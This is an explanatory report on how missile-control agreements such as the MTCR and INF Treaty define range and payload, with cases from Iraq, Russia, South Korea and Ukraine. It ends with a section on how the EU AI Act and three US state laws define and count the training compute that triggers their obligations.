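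The regime divides its control list into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets and unmanned aircraft above the range and payload threshold, along with their major parts, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance systems, and the factories that make them. Members should almost always refuse to export these items, and should never export the factories. Category II contains less sensitive parts, materials and equipment, many of which also have civilian uses, and members decide on these exports case by case. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, no member can veto another's exports in either category. In 1993 the members widened the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction, and added missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or more to Category II, whatever their payload.

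Space rockets count too, since the technology is almost the same. A country could replace a satellite with a warhead.

### How payload changes range

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts like a thrown stone. How far it goes depends mainly on its speed when the engine stops. The rocket equation gives the speed that the engine can add:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

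Here $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust gas, $m_0$ is the missile's mass at launch, and $m_1$ is its mass after the fuel has burned. The payload is part of both masses, but it makes up a larger share of $m_1$. Removing some of it therefore increases $m_0/m_1$ and makes the missile faster.

Gravity and air resistance take away some of this speed during the climb. If $v$ is the speed that remains, a missile that coasts at the best angle over a flat Earth with no air travels

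$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Because range grows with the square of speed, a missile needs only 41 percent more speed to fly twice as far.

Iraq's Al-Husayn missile is a good check on these formulas. During the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s, Iran's Soviet-made Scud-B missiles could hit Baghdad, but Tehran was too far from the border for Iraq's Scuds to reach. Iraqi engineers lengthened the fuel and oxidiser tanks of some Scuds with pieces cut from others. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*, they used three Scuds to make two Al-Husayns.

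The U.S. Department of Defense says that the longer tanks raised the propellant load from about 8,700 to 11,000 pounds, and that Iraq cut the warhead from 2,200 pounds to less than 1,100. The table converts these figures to kilograms and shows the effect of each change. The calculations assume an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second and an empty mass, excluding the warhead, of 1,100 kilograms, or 1,200 with the longer tanks. They also assume that the missile loses 720 metres per second in the climb, the value that gives the ordinary Scud its known range of 300 kilometres.

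| Missile | Warhead | Propellant | Speed after losses | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B | 1,000 kg | 3,950 kg | 1,710 m/s | 300 km |
| Scud-B with half the warhead | 500 kg | 3,950 kg | 2,140 m/s | 470 km |
| Scud-B with longer tanks | 1,000 kg | 4,990 kg | 2,000 m/s | 410 km |
| Al-Husayn, with both changes | 500 kg | 4,990 kg | 2,430 m/s | 600 km |

Published figures for the Al-Husayn's range are 600 to 650 kilometres, close to what the simple formulas give. The match is helped by two errors that partly cancel. The formulas ignore the extra speed that a longer burn loses to gravity, which makes the estimate too long, and they leave out the distance the missile covers before its engine stops, which makes it too short.

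Halving the warhead's weight adds more range than the extra fuel does, and it takes much less work. So an inspector who knows a missile's range with a heavy warhead doesn't know how far it can fly with a lighter one.

The Al-Husayn was a worse missile than the Scud in most other respects. Its CEP was between 1.6 and 3.2 kilometres, compared with about 1 kilometre for the Scud. Many of the missiles broke up on the way down because the changes had upset their balance. But in early 1988 Iraq needed only to hit a city. The U.S. Department of Defense says that Iraqi missiles killed about 2,000 Iranians in seven weeks and that over a quarter of Tehran's population fled.

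Sources disagree about the payload of Iraq's Al-Husayn missile because they count different things. The Washington Institute's *Assessing Iraq's Al-Husayn Missiles* puts it at about 190 kilograms, compared with a 1,000-kilogram warhead on the Scud. The Wisconsin Project's figures suggest that 190 kilograms was the weight of the explosive alone, down from 800 on the Scud. The whole warhead, including its casing, weighed up to 500 kilograms. That is right at the MTCR's 500-kilogram payload limit, but the missile falls far below the limit if only the explosive is counted.

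### The definitions in the MTCR annex

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines payload as the total mass a missile can carry or deliver that is "not used to maintain flight". Under this definition, the larger figure for the Al-Husayn is the correct one. The annex defines range as the greatest distance a missile "is capable of travelling in the mode of stable flight", measured over the Earth's surface. Technical notes rule out several ways of understating a missile's capability.

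| Rule | Trick it blocks |
|---|---|
| Range assumes full tanks | Quoting the distance flown on a partial load of fuel |
| Range ignores operating restrictions and the reach of data links | Limiting the missile with software or a short-range radio that the buyer can replace |
| A rocket's range assumes the path that takes it farthest, with no wind | Quoting a test flown on a steep path or into a headwind |
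| An unmanned aircraft's range is one-way, at its most economical speed and height | Halving the distance because the aircraft is supposed to return |
| A ballistic missile's payload includes fuzes, removable supports and decoys | Counting only the explosive |

The annex also requires governments to consider "the ability to trade off" range and payload. Without this clause, a seller could argue that the Scud-B falls outside Category I, because some sources put its range with the standard warhead slightly under 300 kilometres. With a lighter payload of 500 kilograms, it can fly much farther than 300 kilometres.

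Any system that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or copied. A seller therefore cannot avoid the controls on a large rocket's engine by installing it in a small rocket.

The annex gives no formula for trading payload against range, so the exporting government has to do its own modelling. Nautilus Institute's *Ballistics Missile Defense and the Missile Technology Control Regime* does this kind of modelling to test whether an American naval interceptor exceeds the regime's limit. The interceptor carries a very light device that destroys a missile by hitting it, so the paper recalculates the interceptor's range with a 500-kilogram payload. The calculation relies on guesses for some specifications that were not public. A government reviewing its own manufacturer's product has better data, but it may also want the sale to go through.

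### Al-Samoud 2 and the 150-kilometre limit

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. It did not specify a payload for measuring that range. Iraq could still develop shorter-range missiles, and it built one called Al-Samoud around the engine of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile.

UN inspectors were absent from Iraq from the end of 1998 until late 2002. When they returned, Iraq was producing a new version of its Al-Samoud missile, the Al-Samoud 2. Iraq declared the results of its flight tests to UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission. *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, a news report from February 2003, says that 13 of 40 flights exceeded the limit. The Washington Institute gave the missile's tested range as 183 kilometres.

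That was 22 percent over the limit, but it took only about 10 percent more speed. Iraqi officials argued that some of the test missiles had lacked guidance equipment and so were lighter than the finished weapon. The resolution did not mention payload, so it could not settle the argument. UNMOVIC (2005) later explained that missiles far above the limit, such as the Scud or the Al-Husayn, were easy to rule on. It added that close to the limit, weather and other test conditions affected the result, and the ruling required expert judgement.

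The inspectors also checked the missile's diameter. In 1994 the head of UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor, had told Iraq to keep its missiles narrower than 600 millimetres. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) records that Al-Samoud 2 was 760 millimetres wide, up from 500 in the previous version. An inspector could measure the diameter with a tape measure, and the result did not depend on the wind or on what the missile had carried in a test.

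Diameter is useful because it limits the fuel a missile can hold. At a fixed length, a tank's volume grows with the square of its diameter, so the new body could hold about 2.3 times as much propellant. It also had room for two SA-2 engines side by side. With two engines and longer tanks, the missile could have flown far beyond 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq was trying to build this version, and thought it would have needed a better guidance system. The diameter rule was meant to limit what Iraq might later do with the missile, so breaking it was weaker evidence about the missile's current range.

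Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, asked experts from seven countries to review the flight data. He told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 (*Report by Hans Blix*) that they agreed unanimously that both declared versions of the Al-Samoud 2 could exceed the limit. A week later he wrote to Iraq that the missile was illegal.

The experts could not decide whether a second missile, Al-Fatah, exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq gave its range as 144 kilometres, but one had flown 161. Flying that far took less than 4 percent more speed than flying 150. The experts asked for more data, but the inspectors left Iraq before they could obtain it.

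The inspectors also controlled solid-fuel missiles such as Al-Fatah by restricting factory equipment. They limited Iraq's propellant mixers to 210 litres each, so Iraq had to make each Al-Fatah motor from five separate batches. The quality of the raw materials varied, and Iraq was still having trouble making the motors work. The mixer limit made producing a larger motor slower and less reliable, but could not prevent it.

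Iraq started destroying its Al-Samoud 2 missiles on 1 March. A progress report on the International Atomic Energy Agency's website lists 55 missiles and 28 warheads as destroyed. Iraq had not finished by 17 March, and the American-led invasion began three days later.

### The RS-26 and the upper INF limit

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever their payload. It defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. The range of a new ballistic missile was the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. The range of a cruise missile, which flies under power like an aircraft, was the distance it could cover in its normal mode of flight before running out of fuel.

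The ballistic rule relied on test flights, which the other side could observe, but it let a country choose which side of the upper limit its missile fell on. Russia's RS-26 flew about 5,800 kilometres in a test in May 2012, from Plesetsk in the north-west to Kamchatka on the Pacific coast. In later tests it flew only about 2,000 kilometres. Because the rule used the longest flight, the missile was legally intercontinental, so it fell outside the INF ban and would instead have counted under the limits of New START.

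Extending a missile's range from 5,500 to 5,800 kilometres takes less than 2 percent more speed, which designers can gain by slightly reducing the payload. Critics in Congress suspected that Russia had done this with the RS-26 to legalise a missile meant for targets in Europe. The Obama administration did not call the RS-26 a violation, and the administration was right under the wording of the INF Treaty.

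Russia reportedly dropped the RS-26 from its weapons programme in 2018. In November 2024, when the INF Treaty was no longer in force, it fired a new intermediate-range missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said the design was based on the RS-26.

### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The dispute over the lower limit did much more damage. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had concealed the missile's range.

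The treaty let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia replied in January 2019 by showing the missile's container to journalists and foreign military attachés. It said the 9M729 could fly 480 kilometres, 10 less than an older missile, because it had a heavier warhead and no extra fuel. This was physically plausible, but observers could not tell from the container how much fuel the missile held. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had no right to examine the tanks or watch a test. They also kept their own flight data secret, although their NATO allies found it persuasive and publicly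 backed the accusation in December 2018.

Russia made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States denied that they could. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later it used a land-based version of the same type of launcher to fire a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres.

President Putin then promised not to deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this promise, citing American missile deployments in Europe and Asia.

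That October, Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing 9M729s at their country since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they identified it correctly, it flew at least two and a half times the 480 kilometres Russia had given as the missile's maximum range. Russia could have modified the 9M729 after 2019, but the flight makes its earlier figure much harder to believe.

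## How missile power grew outside range and payload limits

Under the MTCR's rules, governments are supposed to consider range and payload together, because a missile can fly farther if it carries less. South Korea's missile agreement with the United States also limited both until 2017, when the two countries dropped the payload limit but kept the range limit. South Korea then built some of the heaviest conventional missile warheads in the world. In Ukraine, Russia has instead used attack drones that fly very far but weigh only about 200 kilograms in total, less than half the payload at which the MTCR's strictest controls begin.

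### South Korea's missile guidelines

South Korea had a nuclear weapons programme until the mid-1970s, and the United States wanted to be sure that South Korean missiles could not deliver a nuclear bomb. In 1979 it offered South Korea missile technology in return for a range limit of 180 kilometres. The guidelines are still classified (Kim 2021, *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*), so published accounts rely on officials and the press. The table mostly follows Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020), but the 1979 payload limit comes from TWZ's *Ballistic Missile With Absolutely Massive Bunker-Buster Warhead Fielded By South Korea*.

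| Year | Range limit for ballistic missiles | Payload limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg at full range, more at shorter ranges |
| 2017 | 800 km | None |
| 2020 | 800 km, but no limits on solid-fuel space rockets | None |
| 2021 | None | None |

The 2001 limits matched the MTCR threshold because South Korea wanted to join the regime. The regime lets its members build missiles for themselves, but since 1993 the United States had required new members without nuclear weapons to give up missiles above the threshold (Wagner 2001, *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*). It could insist on this because members admit newcomers by consensus. South Korea had asked for a longer range in 1995, and in 1999 the press reported that it was already developing missiles that broke the old limit. Both governments denied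 the reports.

The 2012 revision let South Korea trade range for payload. Park and Hong (2012), in *Korean Ballistic Missile Range Extended to 800-km*, report that the country could put 500 kilograms on an 800-kilometre missile, just over a tonne on a 550-kilometre one, or 1.5 tonnes on a 300-kilometre one. (Asia Business Daily gives 2 tonnes for the shortest range.) Doubling the payload from 500 to 1,000 kilograms cut the permitted range by 31 percent, which is close to how a single missile behaves. A Scud's calculated range falls by 36 percent with the same change. Park and Hong describe the trade as proportional, but strict proportion would have halved the range to 400 kilometres.

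A South Korean general said the new terms had "virtually removed" the weight limit, since a missile with a range of 550 kilometres could reach all of North Korea from the centre of South Korea. In *RoK Missile Rationale Roulette* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Jeffrey Lewis asked why South Korea needed 800 kilometres if 550 was enough. He thought reducing the warhead to 400 kilograms would probably bring Beijing and Tokyo within range.

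Cruise missiles had looser rules. South Korea could give them any range if the warhead weighed no more than 500 kilograms, and a warhead of any weight if the range was no more than 300 kilometres. NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* says some South Korean cruise missiles might reach 1,500 kilometres. Michael Elleman, a former UN weapons inspector quoted in Davenport's *South Korea Extends Missile Range*, thought cruise missiles were a better way to strike North Korea than longer-range ballistic missiles because they were more accurate and harder to destroy before launch.

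### Hyunmoo-4 and Hyunmoo-5

In 2017, after a series of North Korean tests, Presidents Trump and Moon agreed to lift the payload limit on South Korean missiles. *South Korea Tests New Ballistic Missile* (Dahlgren, 2020) reports that South Korea first tested the Hyunmoo-4 in March 2020 and that one of the two missiles failed. The missile reportedly carries 2 tonnes over 800 kilometres, four times the payload the 2012 terms allowed at that distance.

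The Carnegie Endowment calls the Hyunmoo-4 the most serious challenge to the spirit of the US-South Korean missile guidelines. With half its payload, the missile would fly more than 1,000 kilometres. When South Korea had limits on both range and payload, they also restricted the size of the rocket. Once the payload limit was gone, engineers could build a much larger rocket and keep it within the 800-kilometre range limit by loading it heavily. South Korea could then increase the range by fitting a lighter warhead. This was hardly a loophole, since the United States had agreed to remove the payload limit.

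Presidents Biden and Moon ended the guidelines in May 2021. South Korea first paraded the still larger Hyunmoo-5 in October 2024, and a government spokesperson confirmed in January 2026 that deployment had begun. Mandal's *South Korea deploys Hyunmoo-5 ballistic missile* gives the missile's weight as 36 tonnes, including a warhead of about 8 tonnes.

The rocket equation gives a rough estimate of how much this warhead reduces the missile's range. The table assumes a single-stage rocket whose structure makes up a tenth of its weight without the warhead. It also assumes an exhaust speed of 2,500 metres per second and a loss of 800 metres per second of speed during the climb.

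| Warhead | Calculated range |
|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | 520 km |
| 6 tonnes | 720 km |
| 1 tonne | 2,200 km |
| 500 kg | 2,600 km |

Published estimates are broadly similar. Mandal gives 300 to 3,000 kilometres, depending on the warhead, and TWZ says most reports put the range at 600 kilometres. Yang writes in *Extending the Range of the Nuclear Bomb-Level 'Hyunmoo-5 Monster Missile'* that an upgraded version would fly more than 600 kilometres with 6 tonnes. Naval News' *South Korea’s Hyunmoo-V Ballistic Missile and Joint Strike Ship* reports that a South Korean legislator's office has estimated up to 5,000 kilometres with a lighter warhead. Reaching 5,000 kilometres would take 28 percent more speed than the last row of the table shows, so the estimate is either too high or assumes a more efficient design, such as a two-stage rocket.

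South Korea wants the Hyunmoo-5 to destroy deep bunkers. *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles* (Davenport, 2025) reports the defence minister's claim that a salvo of 15 to 20 would have an effect similar to a nuclear warhead's. TWZ calls such comparisons misleading, and arithmetic supports that view. By some accounts, only a fifth of the warhead is explosive and the rest is heavy metal. Twenty warheads would then contain 32 tonnes of explosive. Their impact might add the energy of another 90 tonnes of TNT, and the total would still be under 1 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. But the heavy metal helps the warhead break through rock and concrete before it explodes, so the missile could destroy a bunker that a larger explosion on the surface would leave intact.

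South Korea has since begun testing a weapon whose range is harder to observe. On 8 October 2026 it launched its first hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its booster, descends and steers towards the target, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026). Five days earlier North Korea had tested what seemed to be a hypersonic missile. The South's military said the missile flew 700 kilometres, while the North claimed 1,000. The North may have exaggerated, but the figures could also differ because a low-flying missile can drop below a radar's horizon before it lands.

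### How satellite guidance helped small warheads

Before satellite navigation, a long-range missile usually found its way by inertial guidance. Instruments measured every acceleration, and a computer added these up to estimate the missile's position. Small errors also added up, so the estimate got worse during the flight. A good aircraft system drifts by about one nautical mile an hour. A propeller-driven drone with such a system, flying at 180 kilometres an hour, would be about 10 kilometres off course after the five and a half hours it needs to cover 1,000 kilometres.

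A satellite navigation receiver calculates each new position from the arrival times of radio signals, so its error does not grow with the distance travelled. Civilian receivers are cheap and usually accurate to within about 10 metres.

Accuracy matters much more than the weight of the warhead. Suppose a 50-kilogram warhead has to land within 15 metres of an electrical transformer to wreck it. With a CEP of 10 metres, the accuracy formula used for missile silos gives it a 79 percent chance. The Scud's 1,000-kilogram warhead is twenty times as heavy, but by the cube-root rule its lethal radius is only 2.7 times as large, or about 41 metres. With the Scud's CEP of about 1 kilometre, it has roughly one chance in 900 of wrecking the transformer. A small warhead still can't do much to a deep bunker, but it can easily damage power stations, fuel tanks and radars.

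Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a defender can drown them out with a jammer. Russia has responded by fitting its drones with antennas that have several receiving elements. The electronics compare the signals arriving at each element and cancel those from the jammer's direction. An antenna with 16 elements can in principle block jammers in 15 directions. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) names these antennas as one reason more drones reached their targets in 2025. It also mentions cameras and modems that let an operator steer the drone in flight, and the short distance between the front line and many of the targets.

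### Attack drones in Ukraine

Russia now builds the Geran-2, its own version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drone. It normally carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms and has a reported range of up to 2,500 kilometres. An early assessment reproduced by Kyiv Post judged the payload too small for the deep strikes Russia wanted, but Russia could afford to launch thousands of the drones. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of each at $50,000 to $70,000, and that of a simple decoy drone at only $2,000 to $3,000.

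By Anokhin's count, Russia launched 54,538 drones of this type in 2025, including decoys, and 7,263 hit something. The hit rate rose from about 3 percent in January to 17 percent in December. Decoys made up roughly 40 percent of the launches, so the hit rate for armed drones was higher, about 23 percent for the year. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* similarly gives about 5,000 launches a month and hit rates of 15 to 20 percent. These figures depend on wartime reporting. In Anokhin's table, hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches, so the interceptions must also include drones that crashed or got lost.

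At 50 kilograms each, the 7,263 warheads weighed about 360 tonnes in total, roughly half the weight of the shells carried by one battleship of the 1920s. At Frontliner's prices, each hit cost Russia about $230,000 to $320,000, including the drones and decoys that missed.

Counting hits also understates the drones' effect. In raids of more than 400 drones, Russia usually fires missiles as well and uses the drones mainly to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. On the night of 26 December 2025, only 25 of 519 drones hit their targets, but the defenders had to deal with the others while missiles were arriving.

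The attacks grew in 2026. Ukraine's General Staff counted 6,473 strike drones in October and claimed to have shot down 4,859 of them, or 75 percent, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Anokhin gives 3,063 strike drones for October 2025, so if the two counts use the same definition, the number more than doubled in a year. The General Staff claimed to have stopped 89 percent of the ordinary drones but only 66 percent of the faster, jet-powered ones. The figure for jets rose to 77 percent in the week of 22 to 28 November, but by then jets made up nearly six in ten of all drones launched, including decoys (UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*).

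Ukraine sends even more drones into Russia, if Russian figures are right. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* ("15,800 drones shot down over Russia in November", 2026).

The MTCR still covers these weapons, because their range alone puts them in Category II. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France argued that Iran's deliveries to Russia broke a UN resolution, because the resolution's control list included Category II. But Iran has never belonged to the regime, and the strong presumption against exports applies only to Category I. A 200-kilogram drone is too light to qualify for Category I, even if its builders trade all its range for payload.

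### Large drones and the American reinterpretations

The same threshold did cover large drones that return to base after watching or attacking a target. The American Reaper carries about 1,700 kilograms and has a range of about 1,850 kilometres. The MTCR therefore put it in Category I alongside missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead, although it flies slowly and air defences can shoot it down fairly easily.

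In March 2018 the United States proposed to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, other than cruise missiles, as Category II. It discussed the idea with the other members for two years but could not get the consensus it needed. In July 2020 it adopted the speed test as national policy. The Arms Control Association says this freed the Predator and the Reaper from the strictest controls.

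Christopher Ford, the official responsible, set out the case in a government paper, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He argued that members were losing sales of harmless drones to countries outside the regime, especially China, which took less care over who bought them. He also thought that any standard based on fixed technical numbers would work less well as technology advanced. Under the new policy, officials would still examine each sale and could refuse it, and the old presumption would continue to apply to cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones.

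Critics said the change could weaken the regime by opening new ways around it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2020). Ford answered that the guidelines contain a presumption against Category I exports, which can be overcome. He was right about the wording, but by his own account most members had treated the presumption as a ban, and much of the regime's force came from that habit. If other members wrote their own exceptions, Russia could do so too.

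Speed is also a doubtful measure of danger. It matters if the target has good air defences, but a slow drone might well reach the capital of a country without them. The ordinary Shahed drone flies at less than a quarter of the speed limit in the American rule.

In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews crewed aircraft. This could also help manufacturers sell jet-powered combat drones that fly too fast to qualify for the 2020 exception. Press reports linked the change to a possible sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

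The strongest argument for the 2025 policy is that the MTCR has never covered crewed aircraft. An F-16 fighter can carry several tonnes of bombs, including nuclear ones, so the regime's rules were stricter for an aircraft merely because it had no pilot. However, a government can send an unmanned aircraft on a one-way mission that pilots might refuse. Human rights groups also worried about how buyers would use the drones, a serious concern that a payload limit was never meant to address.

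### Black Shaheen and BrahMos

Exporters also designed missiles to stay just below the limit, or described them as doing so. In the late 1990s France and Britain agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, a version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. The sellers gave its range as under 300 kilometres, calculated at sea level. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the United States calculated a range of more than 400 kilometres at altitude and considered the sale a violation.

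Both calculations could be correct, because air is thinner higher up, so a missile meets less resistance and uses less fuel per kilometre. Storm Shadow normally flies low to avoid radar, so the sea-level figure was a reasonable estimate of the range the buyer would get. But a government that wants to know what a missile can do should use the longer distance. In 2002 the members standardised how they calculate a cruise missile's range, but the sale still went ahead.

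India and Russia advertised a range of 290 kilometres for BrahMos, a cruise missile they developed together. Russia belonged to the MTCR and India did not, so a range of 300 kilometres or more would have brought the project under closer control. India joined the MTCR in June 2016. By March 2017 it had tested a version that could fly about 450 kilometres, and it has since worked on one with a range of about 800.

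Nine months is very little time to redesign a missile, so the original BrahMos could probably have flown farther than 290 kilometres, or needed only small changes to do so. Its 200-to-300-kilogram warhead was always well below the 500-kilogram limit. The range limit still affected what India could sell. The BrahMos missiles it began delivering to the Philippines in 2024 were the 290-kilometre version.

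### Whether the MTCR slowed missile programmes

Defenders of the MTCR point to countries that gave up missiles. The Arms Control Association lists several programmes that the regime is credited with stopping or slowing. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile called Condor II. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or space-rocket projects, and the regime hampered missile programmes in Libya and Syria. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining the regime.

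These programmes ended or slowed, but the list does not show how much the MTCR contributed. South Korea had accepted its first range limit eight years before the regime existed, in a direct deal with the United States. Argentina was under American pressure when it gave up Condor II, but it also had a new government and a severe economic crisis. Iraq lost its share in that project but already had the Al-Husayn missile.

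The evidence that the Missile Technology Control Regime restrained missile programs is stronger for countries that wanted to join it. The United States offered them membership, which gave easier access to civilian rocket technology, if they limited their own missiles. It made exceptions, such as letting Ukraine keep its Scuds in 1998, but Poland and the Czech Republic gave up missiles they already owned.

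American sanctions added to the pressure. US law requires the government to penalize certain missile exports, typically by barring the seller from government contracts and arms sales for two years. After several years of such restrictions, China promised in 2000 not to help other countries build ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It no longer sells complete missiles, but the members rejected its application to join because Chinese firms were still supplying sensitive technology.

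Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan built ballistic missiles with ranges over 1,000 kilometres despite the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). They had varying amounts of foreign help, including Chinese help for Pakistan, and some have become suppliers themselves. Ford blames most missile proliferation on countries outside the MTCR. That suggests members have limited their exports, though countries willing to do so were also more likely to join.

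## How AI laws define and count training compute

Standard displacement was a sum of many weights, and the 1922 treaty had to specify which ones to include. AI laws must likewise specify which computations count toward training compute, because developers train a model in several stages, often using other models.

The EU's trigger of $10^{25}$ FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations, and three American states now use a line ten times higher.

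### Estimating the total

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds it text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely.

Each prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. The total is therefore roughly

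$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token therefore needs half as much compute per token as a dense model with 100 billion.

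Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.6 \times 10^{13} = 9.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This total is 4 percent below the EU threshold. Another 5 billion parameters or 800 billion tokens would raise it to $1.01 \times 10^{25}$, just above the threshold.

A more careful count could do the same without any change to the model. The simple formula omits some computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues report $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by the simple formula and $4.06 \times 10^{25}$, or 7 percent more, by a detailed one. The same correction would put the example at $1.03 \times 10^{25}$.

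Developers can also work from their hardware. The Commission's second formula is

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time they run in seconds, $H$ their peak speed in operations per second, and $U$ the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. If 4,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed for 70 days, they would perform about $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Four more days, or an improvement from 40 to 42 percent, would take the total over the line.

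### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

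A developer can contest this presumption, but it must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe. Its best argument is probably that other models are now more capable, because the Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as models improve, while the compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it.

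The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. Annex XIII's criteria include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results and its number of users. If the compute figure is missing, the Commission can use the cost, duration or energy consumption of training instead.

Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes $10^{25}$ as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust and supplement with tests of capability. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ because they thought the existing one would cover too many models for regulators to examine properly. Their forecasts of how many models would cross $10^{25}$ by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. The Commission has so far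 left the threshold unchanged.

The three American states use the same threshold as the revoked executive order, $10^{26}$ operations. California's law came first, in September 2025. AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. The EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, but this makes little difference while developers train mainly with those.

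California also has a revenue test. Any developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents. Only a developer whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to models that used both more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. At 40 percent of peak speed, an H100 would take about 70 million hours to perform $10^{26}$ operations. That would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, but $98 million at $1.40, which is below the limit. The cost test would therefore have exempted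 larger and larger models as computing became cheaper.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a frontier model. It also uses California's revenue test to identify large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which uses the same definition and revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits.

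| Law | Compute line | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Above $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Above $500 million a year | 1 January 2027 |
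| Illinois SB 315 | Above $10^{26}$ operations | Above $500 million a year | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed the $10^{26}$ threshold today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

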